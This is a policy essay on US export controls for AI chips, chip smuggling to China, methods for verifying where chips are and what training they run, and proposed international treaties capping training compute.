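Until November, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could usually rent one abroad. BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network is not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026).

The new rule, in force since 19 November, leaves that principle mostly intact and controls the chips instead. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out how it works. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner later starts renting them to such customers. Data centres that were already serving those customers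 have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS also now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it fears buyers there will pass them on. American companies' own data centres in those countries are largely exempt.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s at one data centre or a group of linked ones. In 90 days, that many chips could train a model with about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fortieth of California's threshold. The limit is strict today, but if training efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, 900 chips will be enough in two years to match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now. BIS would have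 to keep lowering the limit, and is taking comments on it until 19 January 2027.

The rule also depends on what the exporter knows, and a customer's name may reveal little about who owns or controls it. Banks handle this problem with "know your customer" checks. They identify the people behind an account, ask what it is for and watch for activity that does not fit. A cloud provider could run similar checks before renting out thousands of chips, and repeat them when a small customer suddenly becomes a large one.

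No general American law requires cloud providers to check who their customers are. The Biden administration proposed such a rule in January 2024, which would also have made providers report large training runs by foreign customers, but left office without finalising it. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June, would only let providers report suspicious customers voluntarily, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). That seems too weak, because providers that report customers lose business to competitors that don't. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without compulsory checks the US government cannot know how its existing controls are failing. Records from these checks would also help in an emergency, when officials might need to find out within hours who is running a dangerous system on rented chips.

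### Three bills in the defence package

Congress is about to put much of this into law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes three bills that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defence bill.

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, restrict Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips abroad, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
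| Chip Security Act | Direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, with 150 days for allied countries to align their own controls |

Negotiators softened the MATCH Act so that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted chipmaking machines in China. An earlier version would have banned servicing outright. The machines need regular maintenance, so a ban would gradually reduce what Chinese factories can make with equipment they already own.

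Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first publicly supported the bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His approval was the last they needed. All three are in the House's final text of the defence bill, and The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that Congress was on track to pass them within days. President Trump would still have to sign the bill. In 2025 the White House backed Nvidia's successful campaign to remove a similar measure from that year's defence bill, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and vetoing one also holds up military policy.

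If Trump signs at the end of December and the periods start then, allies would have until about the end of May 2027 to align their controls, and the Blackwell ban would last until at least the end of June 2028.

### How many chips get through

Nobody has a good count of smuggled chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. US prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, helped divert chips to China, which the company denies.

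Court cases give only a minimum for the number of AI chips smuggled, because prosecutors find only some of the smugglers. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced a case in Texas involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, or about 5,000 chips at $30,000 each. The best-known estimate of the total comes from a 2025 report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. They wrote that smugglers probably took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because they relied heavily on press reports of individual deals and had to judge how many deals never became public.

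Another method is to compare the number of chips a country imports with the number its data centres can run. If a country imports 100,000 chips and has electricity and cooling for 60,000, investigators should ask about the other 40,000. Some may be in storage until a data centre is built, so the gap alone does not prove smuggling.

Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had about 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 and that Chinese companies owned just over a million, excluding smuggled chips. If the median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips is right and all of them were H100s, a year of smuggling would have added less than 1% to the world's total but well over a tenth to China's. An agreement that counted only lawful sales would therefore undercount China's chips, though the uncounted chips would not be enough to erase the American lead.

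### How far behind China is

Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at 81,000 H100 equivalents, which implies about 1.2 million for Colossus 2. The estimate is based on satellite images, a model of how much power the cooling equipment can support, company disclosures and chip data. Horinger should reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028, still far less than Colossus 2 has now.

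China has plenty of electricity but lacks chips, and Huawei's output depends heavily on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese factories make more. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from almost 3 times to 9 times. Its overall lead in computing power produced would therefore shrink from roughly 200-fold to 100-fold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. Huawei hopes to catch up by stacking circuits vertically, but its first AI chip of that kind is not due until 2030.

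Chinese developers are nevertheless using Huawei's chips more. DeepSeek said in December that the Ascend 950 already handles substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Training is harder to move to Chinese chips because it needs thousands of chips to work together for weeks. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that for the next few years developers will prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them. That may be changing, as Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's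 claim that it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips.

### Do controls help or hinder an agreement?

Amodei would keep the controls while seeking coordination with China, and he supports all three bills (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He thinks a longer American lead leaves more time for safety work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States exported three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

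Chip controls probably delay Chinese developers, but by less than the chip gap suggests. Suppose a Chinese developer has a twentieth of its American rival's compute, and both use compute six times more efficiently each year. If nothing else differed, the Chinese developer would match each of its rival's models about 20 months later, because efficiency would grow 20-fold in 1.67 years (6^1.67 ≈ 20). Chinese models seem to trail by less than that. Their developers can learn from published research and from the outputs of American models, and some have rented chips abroad.

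The second worry is that controls remove China's reason to sign. A country that is behind has little to gain from a cap that keeps it behind, and Beijing is unlikely to see a government that denies it chips as a neutral partner on safety. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports Beijing's objections when Congress moved to add the three bills to the defence package in July. But a country that is behind might welcome an agreement that also slows the leader. The controls could even help if the United States offered to relax them in return for inspections. The AI OVERWATCH Act would make that offer harder because a president could not promise Blackwell chips during the ban. Beijing's own limits on the H200 suggest it would not give up much for more American chips of that generation.

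Controls also encourage a rival supply chain, since Chinese companies that cannot rely on Nvidia have to help Huawei improve. They are not the only cause, because China was already spending heavily on its own chip industry years before 2022, and it kept favouring domestic chips after Washington allowed H200 sales. Selling more American chips might slow Huawei down, but it would not persuade Beijing to depend on Nvidia again.

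The rival supply chain matters most for verification. As long as Chinese developers need foreign chips, suppliers can require the chips to include location-checking features. Once Huawei can meet Chinese demand alone, inspectors will need China's consent to check anything. Based on Epoch AI's figures, Huawei won't be close to that in 2028, and 2030 is harder to predict. The controls are therefore most useful if governments negotiate while the controls still work, but the US government has so far treated them as a substitute for negotiating.

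### Lessons from the Nuclear Suppliers Group

Export controls fail if one supplier sells what another has refused. Nuclear exporters faced this problem after India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 and published common guidelines in 1978. Their group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments.

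The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no treaty. Members agree by consensus on a list of sensitive items and conditions for selling them, and each government then applies the guidelines through its own export laws. The buyer must accept safeguards, meaning inspections and nuclear material accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed how much ordinary industrial equipment Iraq had bought for its secret weapons programme, the members added a second list for such equipment. They also share their refusals, so that a buyer turned down in one country can't simply try the next.

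The guidelines made safeguards a normal condition of nuclear trade, but they have failed in several ways. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network sold enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, partly by ordering parts from a factory in Malaysia, which was not a member. China joined the group in 2004 and later built more reactors in Pakistan without the safeguards the group required, saying that an earlier deal covered them. Other members objected but had no way to penalise China. In 2008, under American pressure, the group exempted India, whose nuclear test had prompted the group's creation.

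The small number of chip suppliers could make coordination easier, because the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control most of the critical stages of production. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the existing export-control body that covers chipmaking equipment, works by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block new controls. That is one reason the United States has negotiated directly with the Netherlands and Japan.

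A chip suppliers' group would, however, differ in purpose from the nuclear one. The nuclear group included both superpowers and offered buyers technology in return for accepting inspectors. Current chip controls offer China no such trade. The five suppliers could add one by agreeing on a common list, telling each other which sales they refuse, and naming the inspections that a Chinese buyer would have to accept. They could use the MATCH Act's 150-day period to start talks on the list, and the end of the Blackwell ban in mid-2028 would be a natural time to offer chips in return for inspections.

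## Verifying where chips are and what they compute

METR can check Anthropic because Anthropic lets it in. If the United States and China agreed on a limit, each would want proof that the other's companies were complying, and probably its military data centres too. Most proposals start with the chips, because inspectors can count them. Inspectors could already count chips fairly well at large sites that a government declares. Checking what the chips compute is harder, and nobody can reliably find a small data centre that its owner wants to hide.

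### How many chips matter

Suppose two governments agree that neither will train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspectors then need to know how many chips a cheat would have to hide. A 90-day run would need about 32,000 H100s to reach that limit, assuming that training uses about 40% of each chip's 10¹⁵ operations a second.

Nuclear safeguards start from a similar calculation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material that might be enough for one bomb, which is 8 kg for plutonium. The agency also sets a detection time, which is how soon inspectors should notice that a significant quantity is missing. It is one month for separated plutonium, which a state could turn into a weapon within weeks, and three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel, which the state would have to extract first.

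How quickly inspectors need to detect a hidden chip cluster depends on its size, because larger clusters can finish a training run sooner. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would take 289 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, while one of 100,000 would take only 29. Inspectors who came every three months could miss the larger cluster's whole run.

The quantity also depends on where the parties set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which set a training compute threshold for a ban, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The strictest bans would be the hardest to police because satellites can pick out only data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more.

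| Ban on training above | H100s needed to break it in 90 days | Could satellites find a site that size? |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | No |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | Probably not |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | Yes, unless the owner hides it well |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 320,000 | Yes |

A full system of verification would follow each chip from the factory to the data centre, and then look for any that escaped.

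| Step | Readiness | Business secrets at risk | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register chips at manufacture | Needs engineering but no new science | Production volumes | Unregistered chips turn up in a data centre |
| Track sales | In use, with large gaps | Customers and order sizes | Buyers' and sellers' records disagree |
| Confirm location | First products on sale | Approximate location | Chips stop replying |
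| Inspect sites | Ready | Layout and number of chips | Serial numbers or power use do not match the records |
| Check workloads | Mostly research | Possibly code, data and model weights | Repeated calculations give different results |
| Search for undeclared sites | Ready for large sites only | Few | A defector or a leak reveals a site that the search missed |

### From the factory to the customer

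Chips are easiest to count at the factory, because few companies make them. Under a chip register, the manufacturer would give each chip an identity number and a secret cryptographic key, and each later owner would report buying it. Nvidia already builds such keys into the H100. Inspectors could check the register against the factory's supplies of other parts. An H100 uses five stacks of fast memory, so if a factory received 500,000 stacks but registered only 80,000 chips, which use 400,000 stacks, its managers would have to account for the other 100,000.

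A register would still be wrong if the buyer lied about who it was. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes allegations that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. A register would have listed those chips under the front companies' names. The research firm TechInsights exposed part of the scheme in 2024 by taking a Huawei product apart and finding a TSMC chip inside.

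Auditors can also pick chips at random and trace each one through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse receipts. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates this method's effectiveness as low because smugglers can forge documents. Nvidia also sells many chips through server makers and distributors, who supply small resellers all over the world. Once a reseller has the chips, Nvidia is not legally responsible for where they go unless it knew of a plan to divert them. BIS has records of total shipments, but they do not show how many chips a site holds today.

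US officials have hidden tracking devices in a few shipments of servers that they thought smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters report summarised in SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025). The devices help to build criminal cases, but a treaty partner would hardly accept hidden tracking as routine.

A register that began in 2027 would leave out the chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million of them, using Epoch AI's data. Researchers have traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Another 1.1 million are in China, and 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace most of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for, enough for 30 clusters of 32,000 chips each. Governments would therefore have to declare their existing chips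 when they join an agreement, and the other parties would need a way to check the declarations.

### Location by signal delay

Satellite navigation is little use for locating AI chips. GPS signals are too weak to pass through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, relies on signal delay instead. A "landmark server" at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the server times the round trip.

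Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km. Light moves through glass fibre at about two-thirds of that speed, which would put the chip within about 1,000 km. The larger figure is safer because a cheat could set up a faster microwave link.

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the owner says the chip is in Malaysia. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, and light takes more than 13 milliseconds to get there and back. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore proves that the chip is not in Hainan or anywhere else in mainland China. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the test proves very little, because the chip could be 6,000 km away or nearby on a slow connection.

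Timing replies from several servers can narrow down a chip's location. Each reply time limits the chip to a circle around one server, so the chip must be where the circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses this overlap to disprove false location claims. It also shows why the servers' registered positions need checking. Of the 169 servers that responded, one returned a time that was physically impossible from its registered position, probably because its operator had given the wrong address.

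The method is cheap, at less than $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers by Avellar and Grunewald's estimate. It is also partly in use. Nvidia made its location tool, Fleet Intelligence, generally available for free in May, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool covers just over 100,000 chips so far, well under 1% of the world's total. The Chip Security Act in the defence package could make such checks compulsory for exports.

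*Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that signal delay backed by physical inspections is the best available way to verify location, but that its shortcomings have had too little attention. For example, a chip can reply only once it is installed and connected to a network, so the method doesn't work for chips in a lorry or a warehouse. A data centre might also have good reasons to keep its chips off the internet.

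The most serious weakness is theft of the key. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting it the main security issue. A smuggler could extract a chip's key, load it onto an ordinary computer in Malaysia, and send the chip to China. The computer's replies would look genuine, so inspectors would discover the theft only when they asked to see the chip.

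Location checks reveal little about a business, and a better design could reveal even less. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) describes a chip that itself measures the delay and reports only whether it is in a permitted area. The Chinese government is still suspicious. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that China's internet regulator had questioned Nvidia over claims that its chips contained location tracking and a remote off switch. CSET recommends that an independent third party, rather than the chip companies, run the servers to avoid a conflict of interest. The third party's home country would also matter to China.

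### Inspecting a site

Inspectors visiting a data centre can check a random sample of the chips on the register by comparing serial numbers. If a tenth of the registered chips are missing, 30 checks have a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of finding at least one missing. If 1% are missing, inspectors need about 300 checks for a 95% chance. At a site with 32,000 chips, they could therefore detect the loss of 320 by checking fewer than one chip in a hundred.

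The calculation assumes that inspectors can recognise a real chip. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server company Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald recount that the men allegedly replaced the missing servers with non-working replicas that had the right labels and serial numbers. Inspectors could guard against this by requiring that each sampled machine be switched on and that its chip sign a random number, as in the location check.

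Avellar and Grunewald also suggest having owners bring chips to inspectors. An owner would get a list of serial numbers and have 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to the nearest US embassy, which is too little time to bring them back secretly from another country. Data centres already replace faulty chips, and one American supercomputing centre with 1,056 chips replaced about 0.45% of them a year. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, but CSET thinks signal delay is more robust than asking owners to post their chips.

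Video is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake, especially now that AI can generate convincing live video. The IAEA seals its cameras in containers that show any tampering. An inspector on a video call can ask staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code chosen a moment earlier. Avellar and Grunewald would use video for routine checks and reserve visits for suspicious sites, partly because BIS has a small budget and outdated technology.

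### Checks built into the chip

Once inspectors have located the chips, they still have to find out what the chips are computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent sources of evidence: features built into the chips, devices that monitor the network, sensors that measure physical signs such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. Each could in principle be enough alone, so anyone cheating would have to defeat all six. The paper cautions, however, that "many of these technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested". The sources that involve people are the closest to ready, though nobody knows how well they would work in a country that punishes informers severely.

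Checks built into chips would give the clearest view of what they compute. When an H100 starts up, it can confirm that its basic software is genuine and issue a signed report, a process called attestation. An extended version could report which program the chip was running and how many operations it had performed, without revealing the model. At regular intervals the chip could also record a hash of the model's weights, which is a short code calculated from them. Changing the weights even slightly changes the hash, and nobody can work out the weights from the hash alone.

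*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 such mechanisms and finds these among the least mature. In April, Nvidia's protected computing mode did not yet cover jobs spread over many chips, such as frontier training runs, which use thousands. The H100 counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding software faults, and the chip's owner can access them through its control software. Secure counters would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough data centres.

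The counters would also have to withstand tampering by an owner who is free to take the chip apart. A government laboratory could probably break into a few chips, but breaking into thousands would be extremely expensive. Ansari thinks tampering only needs to leave traces that inspectors can find later, as with the IAEA's seals. A government could also have a secret flaw built into every chip at the factory, which would be more dangerous because it would compromise them all at once.

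### Network taps and power meters

Equipment outside the chip avoids some of these problems, because inspectors can supply it themselves and fit it to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes putting a device on every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world, to record hashes of everything that passes through. The operator would later give the original data to a secure computer that the inspectors trust, which would check the data against the hashes and keep the contents private. This would make it harder to send out a secretly trained model, though it would not directly stop the training. Guards would still have to watch for people carrying the model out on a hard drive.

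Power use is a promising way to detect training because it rises and falls about once a second as the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that finds this pattern using a single meter for a whole facility, even when the pattern speeds up or slows down. When the operator did nothing to hide the training, the method recognised at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms 1% of the time.

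A 1% rate would still mean about three false alarms a day at every site, since a day contains 288 five-minute periods. Combining a whole day's readings cut the rate to 0.1%. Across 1,000 sites, that is about one false alarm a day, which inspectors could reasonably follow up.

Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The only effective one was to vary the amount of work in each step drastically. It hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but a full day's readings still exposed at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale tests, it also took 93% to 267% more compute to get the same result. If large runs needed as much extra compute, a 90-day run would take about 174 to 330 days, which would give inspectors more time to detect it.

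These power readings all came from a simulation, so the method still needs a test at a working data centre. Other programs with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm. Evidence from real hardware is encouraging but smaller in scale. Gargiulo and Kulp, whom Kimpson and colleagues cite, distinguished training from other work 97% of the time with a fast sensor clamped to the cables that power a chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) also uses measurements from an Nvidia H200. In a test by Rahman and Tajdari, software readings from the chip were 98% accurate, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% when the operator disguised the hardest cases.

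### Repeating part of the work

Inspectors can also ask a developer to declare a training run, then repeat parts of it themselves. The developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals, along with the data used in each interval. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, start from the saved weights, run the same data through the same program and check whether they arrive at the next saved weights.

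Suppose a run of 10²⁶ FLOP has 10,000 segments and the developer has falsified 5% of them. Rerunning 60 segments chosen at random gives a 95% chance of catching at least one falsified segment (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The reruns take 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 17 days on 1,000 H100s. Their results will not match the originals exactly, because large clusters do not always add numbers in the same order and small rounding differences build up. Inspectors therefore have to allow some margin of error, and a clever developer who cheats would try to keep the falsified results within it.

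This is the most intrusive check because it uses the developer's code, data and weights. People usually suggest running it on a neutral cluster that both sides have examined and neither can copy from, but nobody has built one for this purpose.

Repeating declared work also does not show that the chips did nothing else. To check that, inspectors have to compare the declared total with what the chips could have done. If an operator says that its 32,000 chips ran at 30% of capacity when they ran at 40%, a quarter of the work is missing from the declaration. Over 90 days that is 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the European threshold for a model with systemic risk. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem at plants that process large amounts of material. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and its measurements are accurate to within 1%, 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, could disappear within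 the margin of error.

### Sites that nobody declares

Every check described so far depends on inspectors knowing that a site exists. Before 1991 the IAEA inspected only the nuclear material and facilities that Iraq had declared. Its inspectors went to the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year and found the declared material in order. Iraqi scientists were also working on uranium enrichment in other buildings on the same site and at undeclared plants elsewhere. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract bomb material from its declared reactor fuel between inspections. The IAEA learned the extent of this work only after the Gulf War.

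In 1997 the agency adopted a model Additional Protocol, a voluntary addition to states' existing safeguards. States that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines, relevant research and factories that make parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit other places at 24 hours' notice and take swabs to test for traces of nuclear material. The agency also began to assess everything it knew about a country together, instead of checking one facility at a time. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force. Iran had been applying it provisionally but stopped in 2021.

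An AI agreement could copy much of this. Governments would declare chip factories and all large data centres, and inspectors could visit, at short notice, any building with an unusually large power supply. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include short-notice inspections. But past AI computing would be harder to detect than past nuclear work. In 2003 swab samples from the Kalaye Electric Company, an Iranian workshop, contained enriched uranium even though Iran had renovated the building, whereas a data centre leaves no such trace once its owner has removed the chips.

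Inspectors would therefore depend heavily on finding sites while they are running. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how this gets harder as sites get smaller.

| H100s at the site | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, unusual for so small a building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those at a hospital or supermarket |
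| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive; everything fits in a 12-metre container |

The 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis by Joshua Clymer. His program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in satellite images, but missed all four of the smaller ones in his sample. Intelligence agencies may do better. The limit also depends on electrical power rather than the number of chips, so a site just below 10 MW will hold more computing power as chips become more efficient.

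Electricity records could help find hidden sites, but a 10 MW site looks much like a small factory on an electricity bill, and a site with its own generators would not appear in the utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that someone actively hiding a site could conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, although they think the upper end would be difficult. The 32,000 chips that a cheat would need for 10²⁶ FLOP are well within that range. Owners of large sites cannot engineer away the need for more staff, any of whom might talk.

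### Where the two feasibility studies differ

Koopmanschap and Barten are much more confident about known chips than Ansari is. They think governments could already control these chips, provided they are all in monitored buildings. If inspectors were still unsure what the chips were doing, they could cut the power. Koopmanschap and Barten think new chips are manageable too, because governments could halt production at a handful of factories. They expect enforcement to fail first at hidden sites.

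Ansari worries most that inspectors will be unable to prove what known chips are doing. The mechanisms a treaty needs most also need the most research, and governments can insist on them only while a few countries make the best chips. Ansari estimates that this leverage could last until about 2032 (pessimistically) or 2036 (optimistically). If work on secure counters began in January 2027, they would become widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035, possibly after this leverage has ended.

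Koopmanschap and Barten disagree with Ansari largely because they consider only what is technically possible, and set aside the law, commercial interests and national sovereignty. They also assume that each country's own enforcement works, without asking how the United States and China would check each other's. Their answer is more relevant to an agreement to stop training altogether, since inspectors can tell fairly easily whether a building has power. Ansari's doubts matter more for an agreement that limits training but lets companies go on serving customers, because the chips have to stay on.

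### Where chips differ from plutonium

The IAEA has used 8 kg as its significant quantity for plutonium for decades, but the equivalent number of chips will keep falling as training becomes more efficient. At the sixfold annual rate, a model that needs 32,000 chips today would need only 10,000 in about eight months, and satellites could no longer be relied on to find the site. At a threefold rate, that would take about 13 months. A chip register is affected much less because it counts every chip, however few a cheat needs, so it is a better long-term investment than improving the search for hidden buildings. But it would not cover the chips that have already disappeared, and those may work for years. If they failed at the same rate as the chips at the American supercomputing centre, about 98% would still be running after five years.

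A training run, unlike the plutonium for a bomb, can be spread across many places. Developers have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (weights) on computers on several continents, connected by ordinary internet links. In one of these projects, INTELLECT-1, the sites exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. Someone could split 32,000 chips among 32 buildings, each no more conspicuous than a supermarket. Ansari notes that nobody yet knows whether this kind of training can keep up with the frontier. It would also involve more buildings and more people, which would make a leak more likely. Power meters at declared sites would probably still detect the rhythm of the chips' power use in each building, but a cheat would use buildings without meters.

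The hardest difference from nuclear safeguards is that the same chips both train models and run them. A country cannot make a bomb from ordinary reactor fuel without enriching it much further, which takes time, so the IAEA allows itself a year to detect a diversion of low-enriched uranium. But a data centre can switch from serving customers to training within hours. OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, about half of them to serve users. If it could run that half as a single cluster, a training run would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in just over three days. Scheduled visits could not catch that, so inspectors would need instruments that report continuously.

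Even with continuous instruments, training may be harder to distinguish from running a model. Much of reinforcement learning consists of generating attempts at a task, which uses the chips in almost the same way as answering customers. Ansari warns that this distinction may stop being a reliable basis for rules.

An agreement that began before 2030 could not rely on secure counters inside the chips. It would have to use a register, visits, power meters and network taps. The meters and taps have had the least testing under realistic conditions. Either government could test Kimpson and colleagues' method at one of its own data centres in 2027 without waiting for the other. If the method worked, negotiators could offer a check that does not require either side to hand over its code.

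## Binding states to common limits

Registers and power meters are useful only once governments have agreed on a limit for inspectors to check, and so far none have. Governments would have to settle who joins, what members must do, who runs the agreement, how to punish violations, how a member can leave, and how the rules change as AI improves. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Three later designs differ on almost every point.

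| Choice | Ban on large training runs | Agency and chip bargain | Aligned national rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | US and China first, then everyone else | US allies, probably without China | Any country with its own AI rules |
| Main obligation | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP | National rules that meet the agency's standards | Similar thresholds, tests and incident reports |
| Governing body | US-China council, each with a veto | International AI agency | None |
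| Penalty | Sanctions, loss of chips and, as a last resort, force | No advanced chips | Whatever each country's law provides |
| Exit | 12 months' notice and surrender of large clusters | Loss of access to new chips | A change in national law |
| Revision | Council consensus, with a fast track for technical changes | New agency standards | Each country acts separately |

### A ban led by the United States and China

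The strictest design comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, includes a full treaty text. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Under their proposal, the two countries would therefore start the agreement together and bring in other states by offering access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, threatening sanctions.

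| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it at the site, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The ban would start at 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold. It would have ruled out DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Members would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into sites that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a fast, low-precision setting, they take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. An owner of a smaller cluster could experiment freely but would find a banned run impractically slow. A hundred such clusters, linked with no loss of efficiency, could finish one in about a week,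 which is one reason the treaty would also restrict research on training across scattered sites.

The research restrictions go much further, covering better training methods and more efficient chips, because otherwise the compute limit would soon do little to limit what models can do. At the sixfold annual rate of improvement, a legal run at the end of 2026 could match a model that took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year earlier, which is more than R1 took. Inspectors would interview researchers and monitor where they work. In the United States, a ban on publishing such research would probably face a constitutional challenge. A 1979 case about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb might have settled whether the government can suppress privately developed nuclear secrets, but the government dropped it.

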